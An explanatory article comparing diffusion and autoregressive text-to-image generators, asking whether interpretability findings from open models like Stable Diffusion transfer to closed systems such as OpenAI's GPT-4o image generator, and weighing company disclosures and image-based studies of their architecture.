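# Do Interpretability Findings from Open Diffusion Models Hold for Closed Autoregressive Image Generators?

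## How the two kinds of image generator work, and what it means for a finding to transfer

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Two designs dominate. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, refining the whole picture at each step. An autoregressive (AR) generator, like a language model, produces a sequence of tokens, which here make up the picture, and predicts each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL are diffusion models with public weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes), and researchers have used these to study the models' internals in detail. The most used generators are closed, meaning that their owners don't release the weights. OpenAI described one of them, the image generator in GPT-4o, as autoregressive. How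 far findings from open diffusion models apply to such a generator depends first on how many mechanisms the two designs share.

### From prompt to pixels in Stable Diffusion and SDXL

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail nobody perceives, and that a diffusion model working directly on pixels uses much of its computation on that detail. They therefore first trained an autoencoder to compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to restore the image from it. The diffusion model then works only on latents. In SDXL, an image of about 1024 by 1024 pixels corresponds to a latent grid of 128 by 128 positions.

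To train the denoising network, one takes the latent z₀ of a real image, picks a time step t and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The coefficient ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first time step, where the latent is almost clean, to nearly 0 at the last, where it is almost all noise. The network takes zₜ, the time step and the caption c, and outputs ε̂(zₜ, t, c), an estimate of the added noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖².

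Generation runs in the opposite direction, from noise to image. The prompt first passes through a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion this is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match images with captions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives its size as 123 million parameters, compared with roughly 860 million for the denoising network. The encoder returns one vector per text token, and these vectors stay the same for the rest of the process. The sampler then fills a latent with pure noise. At each step, the denoising network estimates the noise, the sampler removes a portion of it, and the slightly cleaner latent becomes the next input. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used 50 such steps when they compared their model with earlier versions. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

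The denoising network is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages down to a coarse middle, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers at several of these resolutions. In such a layer each image position issues a query vector, each text token supplies a key vector and a value vector, and the output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

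where the queries Q come from the image features, the keys K and values V from the text vectors, and d is the length of a query. The softmax gives every image position a set of positive weights that add up to one over the prompt's tokens. Collect the weights that all positions give to the word "dog", lay them out on the grid, and the result is a heat map of where in the picture this layer drew on that word. Attribution maps, which show how strongly each region of an image drew on a given prompt word, begin from weights of this sort.

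SDXL keeps the overall design of earlier Stable Diffusion versions but changes most of the dimensions. Its U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters, it joins the outputs of two text encoders, and an optional second diffusion model, the refiner, reworks the image at the least noisy stage. The attention layers have also moved. According to Podell and colleagues, earlier versions have one transformer block at each of four resolution levels, while SDXL has only three levels, with no blocks at the highest resolution, two at the next and ten at the lowest. A finding about an earlier version, such as "the third attention block sets the style", thus has no obvious equivalent even in SDXL.

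### Autoregressive generation, token by token

An AR generator needs the image as a sequence, which an image tokenizer provides. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the classic two-stage recipe. The first stage trains an encoder, a codebook (a list of learned vectors) and a decoder together. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, the nearest codebook entry replaces that vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the entries. The second stage freezes these parts and trains another network on grids of image tokens, which are the numbers of the codebook entries.

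Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, built the generator LlamaGen on this recipe, with a network they took almost unchanged from the Llama family of language models. The codebook has 16,384 entries. Each token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a square image 256 pixels wide becomes 256 tokens and one 512 pixels wide becomes 1,024. The tokens follow raster order, left to right and top to bottom, and the probability of the whole image x given the prompt c is a product over positions:

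p(x | c) = ∏ₖ p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, c)

At step k, the network outputs a score, called a logit, for every codebook entry. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler uses them to draw one entry at random. That entry joins the sequence as context for the next step. Once the grid is full, the tokenizer's decoder converts it to pixels.

Halfway through denoising, Stable Diffusion has a noisy version of the whole picture, and every part can still change. An autoregressive model that generates in raster order has, at its halfway point, final tokens for the upper half of the picture and none yet for the lower half.

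*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats raster order as a flaw because the patches of an image depend on one another in all directions. The product formula holds for any variables in any order, so the paper's claim that raster order violates a mathematical premise is too strong. But raster order does restrict the context available at each step, so the model cannot fill in the top of a picture from its bottom. The paper's alternative is the next-scale generator, which predicts whole token maps from coarse to fine. The first map is a single token, the last has full resolution, and each map encodes what the coarser ones left out. The model predicts all tokens within a map in parallel, so the product runs over maps instead of single tokens. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten scales for an image 512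 pixels wide, where LlamaGen would need 1,024 steps. Each step covers the whole picture, as a diffusion step does, but adds detail without changing the tokens in earlier maps.

Hybrid generators combine an autoregressive (AR) transformer with a diffusion process. Some do both in one network. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a single transformer that predicts text token by token and, after a marker that opens an image, denoises a block of image patches that all attend to one another. Other hybrids work in two stages. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an AR network first produces 729 discrete image tokens, and a diffusion model then renders the picture from the AR network's internal vectors for those tokens. GLM-Image passes its AR tokens to a diffusion transformer to guide coarse content and layout, according to *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation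 via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026). *MAR-GRPO* (2026) describes models whose diffusion part is only a lightweight head, which converts the AR network's outputs into continuous values by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and so avoids the rounding error of a codebook.

In a hybrid, it matters which part determines the picture's content (the backbone) and which part only renders it (the decoder). Chen and colleagues point out that these roles can be reversed even when the components are similar. In Qwen-Image, the language model serves mainly as a text encoder and the diffusion transformer does most of the generating, while in BLIP3o-NEXT the autoregressive half plays the central role. Knowledge about diffusion would therefore help explain the content of Qwen-Image's pictures, but for BLIP3o-NEXT it would mostly explain how the content is rendered.

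### Classifier-free guidance

One piece of machinery passes from diffusion to autoregression almost untouched. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect by extrapolating from the prediction without the prompt to the prediction with it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it for diffusion models. During training they randomly replaced the condition c with an empty one, ∅, so that a single network learned to predict both with and without it. During sampling the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler uses

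guided ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, c) − w · ε̂(zₜ, ∅)

where w sets the strength. (The time step, which the network also receives, drops out of the notation here.) Writing s for 1 + w gives

guided ε̂ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

For LlamaGen, Sun and colleagues apply the same expression to the logits ℓ of the next token:

guided ℓ = ℓ(∅) + s · [ℓ(c) − ℓ(∅)]

The formula makes sense for both kinds of generator because logits and noise predictions are both related to log-probability. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant that the softmax removes. A noise prediction approximates, up to sign and scale, the slope of the log-density of noisy latents. In both cases, a value of s above 1 favours whatever is more probable with the prompt than without it. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, equally likely without the prompt. If the prompt raises one token's logit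 by 1, its probability rises to 73%. With s = 3, the gap between the logits becomes 3 and the probability rises to 95%.

The parallel is looser than the matching formulas suggest. Ho and Salimans warn that the difference between two noise predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, so the log-probability interpretation is an approximation for diffusion. In an AR generator, the comparison also depends on which image tokens precede each prediction. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in adapting a guidance-based concept-removal technique from diffusion models to AR generators. When the prompted and unprompted predictions came from separately generated images, the difference between them was so unstable that training degraded the images before it removed the concept. Giving both predictions the same preceding image tokens stabilised the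 difference.

### The internal objects that each design has

Interpretability researchers record and alter particular objects inside a network, and these objects are less similar between the older open diffusion models and a plain autoregressive generator.

| | Stable Diffusion and SDXL | Raster-order AR generator (LlamaGen) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one step | noise estimate for the whole latent | logits for one token |
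| Axis along which the image develops | time steps | token positions |
| Route by which the prompt enters | cross-attention to fixed text vectors | text at the start of a shared sequence |
| Shape of the network | U-Net with a coarse bottleneck | stack of equally wide layers |

Because of the difference in the second row, an instruction such as "make this change during the first ten steps" means different things in the two models. In Stable Diffusion, the change affects the whole picture while it is still mostly noise, whereas in LlamaGen it applies to the first ten tokens, which form a strip along the top edge. The last row matters when looking for high-level content. In a U-Net, the bottleneck is an obvious place to start because the grid is coarsest there. LlamaGen at 775 million parameters has 36 layers of identical width, and only experiment can show which of them hold comparable information.

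The lower two rows, however, have little to do with diffusion itself. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, replaced the U-Net with a transformer and cross-attention with joint attention. In joint attention, text and image positions form one sequence, with keys K = [K(text); K(image)] and values concatenated the same way, and every position can attend to every other. This changes what a map of attention weights means. The softmax now runs over text and image positions together, so the weights an image position gives to the prompt no longer add up to one and may all be small. The text vectors also change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image. LlamaGen uses a one-way version in which the text comes first and each position attends only backwards, so image tokens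 take in information from the text but not the reverse.

*Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats the joint-attention transformer as the normal architecture of modern models and the U-Net as its predecessor. The method of Jiang and colleagues relies on cross-attention in Infinity, a next-scale autoregressive (AR) generator. A model's form of attention therefore doesn't follow from whether it uses diffusion or autoregression. When a result from Stable Diffusion fails to appear in an AR generator, the reason may be the U-Net or the cross-attention rather than diffusion itself, and finding out requires a comparison that includes a recent diffusion transformer.

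### Transfer of methods and transfer of findings

Interpretability results can carry over from one model to another in two senses. Method transfer means that a technique developed on one model also runs and gives valid results on another. Finding transfer means that a specific fact discovered in one model is also true of another. A method can transfer even when the facts it revealed in the original model do not.

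Attention analysis is one example. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know where Infinity forms a concept such as Batman or nudity. They scored each image position by how much it drew from the concept's words in cross-attention, combining attention weights with value vectors and averaging over many prompts. This calculation is compatible with next-scale generation. To test the scores, they took the top-scoring 5% of positions and swapped in the text vectors of a neutral prompt, with "a person" in place of "The Batman". On a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, detections of nudity fell from 211 to 55. The swap was less targeted than the paper suggests, since FID on ordinary captions, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), rose from 29.32 to 52.42. Still, the scores evidently identified positions with a causal role, which is most of what method transfer requires.

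Locating a concept by layer alone transferred less well. Several of the diffusion methods that Jiang and colleagues build on do this, but they call the approach "highly sub-optimal" for next-scale models, where scale also matters. They found 94.7% of the intercepted concept signal in the first two, coarsest scales. Stable Diffusion has no such scales, so a list of its important layers could not have shown this. When they fine-tuned Infinity to remove nudity, 96 detections remained if they chose where to update by layer alone, compared with 75 if they used layer, scale and position together. This moderate gap, on one concept in one model, shows that a layer list is incomplete but not that it is useless.

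Jiang and colleagues also report results for HunyuanImage 3.0, which they class as a next-scale model. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) contradicts this. It describes an "autoregressive framework", but the model uses next-token prediction only for text and produces image tokens through a diffusion process. That makes it a hybrid by the definitions above, so its results are poor evidence about next-scale generation.

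Researchers can misclassify even a model with public weights and a published description, and a closed model leaves far more room for error. Outsiders can send it prompts and reference images and study the pictures that come back. They cannot record an attention weight, add a vector to a layer or inspect the logits of an image token, so they cannot use a method that requires any of these, however closely the system resembles an open model. Podell and colleagues complained in 2023 that the opacity of closed generators prevents anyone from assessing them faithfully. Researchers nevertheless sometimes state guesses about their design as fact. Chen and colleagues write that in GPT-4o an autoregressive model produces discrete image tokens and a diffusion model refines them, but they offer no evidence for it. They may be right, but outsiders can test a closed system only through its outputs, so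 any claim about its internals is an inference, and a weak one wherever a rival design would have produced the same pictures.

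## What companies have disclosed about their image generators

The claim that OpenAI's image generators are autoregressive depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements. The company has said this plainly only once, in March 2025, about the generator in GPT-4o. It has released four generators since then, and it declined to tell journalists what kind of model one of them was.

### The system card addendum for GPT-4o

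On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced the DALL·E models as ChatGPT's default image generator with one that is part of its multimodal model GPT-4o. It also added to GPT-4o's system card, the document that describes a model's risks, test results and safeguards. In a section on new risks, the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, which "operates as a diffusion model", with 4o image generation, which "is an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT".

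The wording is unlikely to be a slip, because OpenAI is writing in its own name about a named product, in a document for people who want to judge that product's safety. OpenAI also calls the difference "fundamental" and attributes three new capabilities to it: transforming uploaded images, photorealism and following detailed instructions. The causal claim is doubtful, because diffusion models could already transform images and imitate photographs, but it shows how much of OpenAI's account of the risks depended on this difference.

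The contrast with DALL·E holds only for its later versions, which use diffusion. The first DALL·E, from 2021, was itself an autoregressive transformer. OpenAI evidently meant DALL·E 3, the model it used for comparison in its bias tests. Its web page for the addendum has "DALL·E 3" where the PDF has only "DALL·E". The web page contains only the introduction, so readers won't see the word "autoregressive" unless they open the PDF.

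OpenAI's statement omits most of the details an interpretability researcher would want, including the order in which the model predicts image tokens, whether those tokens are codebook entries or continuous vectors, and what kind of decoder produces the pixels. Developers also use "autoregressive" broadly. Tencent applies it to the framework of HunyuanImage 3.0, which produces its image tokens by diffusion. OpenAI's description would fit a transformer that predicts image tokens in sequence and passes them to a diffusion decoder. It would fit poorly with a single network that denoises whole blocks of patches, as Transfusion does, because OpenAI distinguishes its model from diffusion in the same statement.

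It is also unclear how closely the image generator and the chat model are connected. In the introduction, OpenAI places image generation "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, but in the section on safeguards it describes a chat model that can refuse to trigger image generation and a filter that acts after a call to "the 4o image generation tool". That call might go to the same network or to a separate copy that OpenAI trained further on images. Findings about language models could apply quite directly to the image generator if one set of weights does both jobs, but if there is a separate copy, researchers would first have to check how much the further training had changed it.

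### The whiteboard in the launch post

OpenAI published a launch post on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) opens with a generated picture of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, together with the prompt for it. The prompt dictates the text on the board, which starts from a supposition: "Suppose we directly model" p(text, pixels, sound), the joint probability of all three, "with one big autoregressive transformer". Four advantages follow:

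- world knowledge that improves the images
- better text rendering
- learning from examples in the context
- one post-training procedure for everything

The board lists "varying bit-rate across modalities" and "compute not adaptive" under "Cons". The first presumably refers to the uneven amount of information per unit, since a single pixel carries far less than a word. The second would then be that a plain transformer still uses about as much computation on a pixel of blank sky as on a word.

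The board also lists two fixes. One is to "model compressed representations". LlamaGen's tokenizer, for example, reduces the 786,432 colour values of a 512×512-pixel image to 1,024 tokens. The other is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". The prior determines which sequence of tokens is likely, and the decoder fills in the detail lost in compression. The woman draws the resulting pipeline in the bottom right corner, with arrows from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels. Taken as a blueprint, the drawing describes a two-stage hybrid like BLIP3o-NEXT.

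But the whiteboard text comes from a prompt, which is a request for a picture and need not be factual. Another prompt in the same post asks for street signs that forbid witches to park their brooms. The whiteboard text was there to demonstrate long, legible handwriting. It is hypothetical from its first word, doesn't mention GPT-4o, and lists fixes without stating that anyone adopted them. OpenAI therefore didn't claim on the whiteboard that GPT-4o has a diffusion stage, but it did claim in the system card that the model is autoregressive. The system card deserves more weight, although OpenAI published both texts on the same day.

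Still, the whiteboard is some evidence. Whoever wrote the prompt knew the subject, and later in the post OpenAI promotes three of the four advantages by praising the model's text rendering, in-context learning and world knowledge. OpenAI also states directly that it trained its models "on the joint distribution of online images and text", which matches the board's formula except that the formula also includes sound. However, this statement doesn't identify the architecture, since a hybrid can learn a joint distribution too.

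According to heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, Yan and colleagues cited the whiteboard as an "Easter egg" when they speculated that GPT-4o has a diffusion head. They also pointed to the quality and varied textures of its images. The whiteboard justifies testing that hypothesis, but it doesn't support an unqualified statement like the one Chen and colleagues made. OpenAI has since marked the launch post as outdated, and the later version lacks the whiteboard text. Most of the other worked examples are also gone, so the omission doesn't suggest a retraction.

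OpenAI's original post lists as a limitation that the model sometimes crops long images, such as posters, too tightly, "especially near the bottom". This is a further hint that the model generates images from top to bottom, since such a generator could plausibly run out of room. But OpenAI gives no cause, and a fault in layout or in the choice of image size could look the same.

### From GPT Image 1.5 to Images 2.6

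Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* recounts that OpenAI brought the same image-generation technology to developers as gpt-image-1 in April 2025. The addendum's sentence can reasonably cover that model too, but it is harder to extend to later ones.

GPT Image 1.5 came out on 16 December 2025. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch post, *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), describes it as a new flagship model that generates images up to four times faster and edits them more precisely. Neither improvement is evidence of a particular design. Fewer image tokens would speed up an autoregressive generator, fewer denoising steps would speed up a diffusion decoder, and better hardware would speed up both. The small step in the version number suggests continuity with the GPT-4o generator, but version numbers are a marketing decision and don't show whether the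 network changed.

OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. According to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the company's research lead, Boyuan Chen, confirmed that the architecture had been "revamped from scratch" but would not say whether it was diffusion or autoregressive. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* reports that OpenAI declined to answer a question at a press briefing about what kind of model it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* says the company described the model only as a "generalist model" and "GPT for images", and did not rule out a hybrid.

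Chen's remark matters more than the refusal because, after a rebuild from scratch, OpenAI's silence no longer suggests that its 2025 description still holds. The rebuilt model may well be autoregressive again. "GPT for images" could hint at this, since GPT models predict one token after another, but it could equally mean that the model handles many visual tasks, as GPT handles many text tasks. The T in GPT stands for transformer, and recent diffusion models are transformers too, so the phrase is also compatible with diffusion.

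OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not name the model's architecture. The 2025 addendum did so in its section on new safety challenges, but the corresponding section of the 2026 card covers only greater realism and the more convincing deepfakes that could result. The card also describes a thinking mode, in which the system reasons, searches the web and can produce several images from one prompt. This planning happens before the image is generated and could precede either a diffusion or an autoregressive generator, although The Next Web calls it an architectural change.

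OpenAI's per-token pricing does not establish whether the model generates images autoregressively. The Next Web reports a price of $30 per million tokens of image output and a typical cost of $0.04 to $0.35 per image. If output tokens made up the whole cost, an image would take roughly 1,300 to 11,700 of them. The model could produce these tokens one by one, but a diffusion transformer also divides its latent into patches and processes them as a sequence, and a provider could count and bill for those patches in the same way.

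Images 2.5 followed on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has a one-paragraph section headed "Model Data and Training", which likens the new models to "OpenAI's other models". It lists the sources of the training data (the public internet, partners, users, and OpenAI's own trainers and researchers) and describes filters for quality, personal information and harmful content. Nothing in the section would differ between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), doesn't mention the architecture either, but it says developers can choose between two models: Flare, the faster default, and Sunburst, which takes longer and allows more precise editing. OpenAI does not explain whether the two differ in size, number of sampling steps or design, so a result from one might not hold for the other.

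According to the 2.5 card, OpenAI tested the models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity by telling them to generate an image with a visible scratchpad for reasoning and a final answer, then grading only the answer. In a generator that works from top to bottom, a scratchpad near the top would become context for an answer below it, much as written reasoning helps a language model. A diffusion model would refine both parts together. The test doesn't establish which design the models use, because OpenAI adapted it from evaluations for language models, and the card doesn't compare results with and without the scratchpad, which might show whether it helped.

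OpenAI launched the current version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, again as Flare and Sunburst, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a new complexity setting, which controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. A separate quality setting controls detail. This suggests that planning and rendering are at least partly distinct in the product. As with the thinking mode of 2.0, the planning could happen in text before the image is generated, and the generator could be of any kind.

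OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for 2.6 and summarises its subjects as capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The summary doesn't mention architecture, but the card may still discuss it, since in 2025 OpenAI put its statement about the architecture under a heading on safety challenges.

### Which systems the label covers

OpenAI has said that the image generator it launched in GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive. The label also applies to gpt-image-1, which brought the same technology to developers. OpenAI has not stated that either is a hybrid with a diffusion decoder, though the whiteboard makes that a reasonable guess. Calling GPT Image 1.5 autoregressive would be extrapolating from its predecessor. OpenAI rebuilt the architecture for Images 2.0 and declined to classify it, so the 2025 statement does not cover that model or the later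 2.5 and 2.6.

These distinctions affect how useful older research is. A study of GPT-4o's images from 2025 covers a generator whose type is known, but most people now use a newer one. At the launch of 2.6, OpenAI gave a figure of 4 billion images a week across its products, according to Mediasat. Comparing OpenAI's own generators has also become harder, because the company scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, as The Next Web reported. Outsiders would then lose the OpenAI generators known to use diffusion, which they could have compared with GPT-4o's.

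OpenAI's statement is not evidence of how its competitors' models work. Google's Nano Banana 2, which Neowin identifies as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, competes with Images 2.0 for the same users, but the two may work differently. Google or xAI can be cited as the source for calling a Gemini image model or Aurora autoregressive only if the company has said so about that model, and what it says about one version may not apply to the next.

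## What can be inferred from the images themselves

OpenAI's statements leave open whether the image generator in GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder and whether its image tokens are codebook entries or continuous vectors. Within weeks of the launch, two research groups looked for answers in the generated images. One trained a classifier on images from generators of known design and ran it on GPT-4o's output. The other asked GPT-4o to copy images and studied its mistakes. The first group concluded "diffusion" and the second "autoregressive", but these conclusions are mostly compatible.

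### A classifier with two possible answers

*GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from two hypotheses about GPT-4o. The model might be a next-scale generator, which would fit the animation in ChatGPT's interface, where the picture sharpens as it appears. Or it might be a two-stage hybrid with a diffusion head as its decoder. The animation is weak evidence, because a company can display progress however it likes and a denoising model would also produce a picture that sharpens. In support of the hybrid, the paper cites OpenAI's whiteboard picture and the fact that when a user edits one small region, colours and textures often shift across the whole image.

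To decide between the two, Yan and colleagues generated 10,000 images with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a diffusion head. They used the same prompts for both so that a classifier could not tell the sets apart by subject. The prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark of simple scenes such as "a photo of two clocks". The group then trained a binary classifier on the two sets and ran it on images from GPT-4o. OpenAI had no API for image generation at the time, so the group collected these images with scripts that operated the ChatGPT website, using a new chat for each prompt. The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion, which the group call strong evidence for a diffusion head.

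It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the paper doesn't name either generator or report the classifier's accuracy on images held out from training. It also doesn't give the share of GPT-4o's images that the classifier labelled as diffusion, so "consistently" could mean 99% or 80%.

A binary classifier also assigns one of its two labels to every image, even one that belongs to neither class. The most important missing class is raster-order token models such as LlamaGen, which many readers would take OpenAI's word "autoregressive" to mean. If such a model's images resembled the diffusion set slightly more than the next-scale set, the classifier would label them diffusion. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a next-scale design than for a diffusion one.

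Even that reading assumes that the classifier learned something about design. Two generators can also differ in image size, file format, sharpness or colour, and a classifier will use any difference that separates them. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found an extreme case in Chameleon, a benchmark for telling generated images from real ones. Every real image in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is, so a detector could solve the benchmark using width alone. *GPT-ImgEval* mentions no check for such shortcuts. With only one generator per class, its classifier also could not separate the general traits of diffusion heads from the quirks of the one it was trained on.

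### Imperfect copies and the type of token

Yan and colleagues instead based their argument about tokens on how well GPT-4o copies images. When they asked it to return an image unchanged, it often visibly altered the lighting, colours and faces. They reasoned that discrete, codebook-based tokenizers are known for strong and stable reconstruction, so a system that copies badly probably doesn't use one. They also cited work suggesting that discrete tokens impair a model's understanding of images. They concluded that GPT-4o uses continuous tokens, and sketched four possible architectures that have different image encoders but all use a diffusion head.

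Measurements from the other group contradict the premise about reconstruction. Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *VTBench*, passed images through the encoders and decoders of open models, with no generator in between, and compared the results with the originals. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For colour values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

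where MSE is the mean squared error, so a higher PSNR means a closer copy. The table gives their results for 100 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Its last column converts each PSNR into a typical error per colour value.

| System | Tokens | PSNR | Typical error (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | continuous | 41.5 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | continuous | 38.5 | 3 |
| Infinity, larger tokenizer | discrete, next-scale | 37.6 | 3 |
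| LlamaGen, 16-pixel patches | discrete, raster order | 28.6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, whole system | undisclosed | 15.4 | 43 |

The continuous encoders copy images most accurately, so a bad copy would, if anything, be evidence that the generator uses discrete tokens. That evidence would be very slight, because Infinity's discrete tokenizer copies nearly as accurately as Stable Diffusion 3.5's continuous encoder.

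GPT-4o's error is so much larger than the others that the tokenizer is unlikely to be the main cause. Lin and colleagues could not isolate GPT-4o's tokenizer, so they asked the whole system to recreate each image exactly, and they treat the result only as a reference point. A system that crops a picture or moves it by a few pixels gets a poor PSNR even if the copy looks right. GPT-4o had also generated the test images. Pandey shows that the output of a latent diffusion model barely changes when it passes through the model's own autoencoder again. If GPT-4o's decoder has a matching encoder with the same property, re-encoding alone would have barely changed the test images. The large errors suggest that GPT-4o redraws the picture from an internal description, which a system with either type of token could do.

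The tests with text support this interpretation. On 100 film posters, GPT-4o's PSNR was 17.8, yet text-recognition software found errors in 1.8% of the characters. LlamaGen's tokenizer reproduced the pixels more closely, with a PSNR of 27.4, but had a character error rate of 49%, though on images half as wide. One would expect a system that reads a poster and then redraws it to keep the words correct while changing the pixels. However, GPT-4o's character error rate also reached 49% on images of whole paper abstracts in small type.

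### Unreadable text that GPT-4o made readable

Lin and colleagues based their own conclusion about GPT-4o's design on a more unusual test. They blurred the text in images of paper abstracts until people could no longer read it, then asked each model for an exact copy. Three diffusion-based editing models (InstructPix2Pix, Step1X-Edit and IC-Edit) reproduced the illegible text, but GPT-4o returned crisp, coherent sentences. When the researchers then asked GPT-4o to transcribe the blurred original, the transcript closely matched the text it had drawn.

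Some researchers infer that GPT-4o generates images through language understanding. They hypothesise that it has a unified autoregressive architecture, in which one pretrained language model processes text and image tokens in a single sequence. In further tests, GPT-4o added a long sentence to a picture of a blackboard in matching handwriting, then removed part of the sentence and restored the background. They argue that diffusion models tend to copy low-level patterns faithfully, including noise, whereas a language model makes strong predictions about which words should follow one another.

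The group go too far in describing the restored text as a hallucination on the grounds that the blurred images contained no readable characters. One of the transcripts is recognisably the real abstract of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a small language model, with a few details garbled, so the blur had evidently left enough information for GPT-4o to work out most of the words. The result still suggests that a language model was involved, because knowing which sentences are likely helps in deciphering blurred text.

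This result is much weaker evidence that the same model also generated the image. The chat model that calls OpenAI's image generation tool could have read the blurred abstract, written its sentences into a prompt and passed that prompt to any generator that renders text well, even a pure diffusion model. The failure of three open editors doesn't rule out this possibility, since they may differ from GPT-4o in size and training data as well as in their use of diffusion.

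### Traces of the decoder and errors of the backbone

A two-stage hybrid such as BLIP3o-NEXT would produce both results. If GPT-4o works this way, its backbone determines the wording of any text in the image and its decoder renders the letters. A classifier trained on pixels responds largely to fine texture, which comes mostly from the decoder. Mistakes in wording and meaning come from the backbone, or from a language model that prepares its input. Yan and colleagues could therefore be right about the decoder, and Lin and colleagues about the backbone.

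Studies of image detectors support the part of this explanation that concerns pixels. Diffusion editing tools pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder even when they change only a small area. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) attributes about 97% of the resulting spectral change in the unedited areas to the autoencoder and under 2% to the denoiser. The classifier's "diffusion" label may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the denoising. An autoregressive model that predicted continuous vectors could use the same kind of autoencoder, and its images might then carry the same traces without any denoising.

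Pandey shows how specific such traces can be. His method passes an image through an autoencoder, then uses a pretrained vision network to measure how much the copy differs from the original. Generated images change less than photographs because they are already close to what the decoder can produce. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, the method detected 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a near-identical version of that decoder. If slightly different versions of one decoder leave such different traces, diffusion decoders as a family may have no common signature. A trained classifier could learn broader features than this method uses, but training it on a single diffusion head does little to encourage that.

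The two groups disagree about the decoder. Lin and colleagues consider a next-scale tokenizer and a diffusion-based one, and think the former more likely because its tokens suit a language model's input and output format. This is an argument from engineering convenience, and they offer no measurement that favours either decoder. The classifier rejected the next-scale option, and its result should count for more here despite its flaws.

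### Upscaling and other processing after generation

GPT-4o tends to return sharp pictures even when the user asks for blurry ones. Yan and colleagues suspect that the system enlarges its images in a final super-resolution step, and they support this with results from NPR, a detector designed to find traces of upsampling. They write that NPR reaches 99% accuracy on GPT-4o's images, but their table lists 78.25%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The lower figure would be no particular sign of upscaling, because it would put NPR only fourth among the seven detectors they tested, less than half a point above a general-purpose detector built on CLIP. In the same passage, they put most of the detectors above 95%, though only one of the seven in the table reaches that level.

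If GPT-4o does upscale its images, the upscaler changes the pixels last, and the classifier may have responded to its effects. A next-scale generator followed by a diffusion upscaler could then be labeled "diffusion", which would be accurate only for the final step. Yan and colleagues also mention watermark-like features in the images, which would be another trace unrelated to the architecture.

Other processing removes traces. In Pandey's tests, resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the trained detectors' performance by 19 to 27 percentage points. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that try to identify an image's source, since compression and noise can hide the differences between generators. The absence of an expected trace is therefore weak evidence too, unless the image comes straight from the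 generator.

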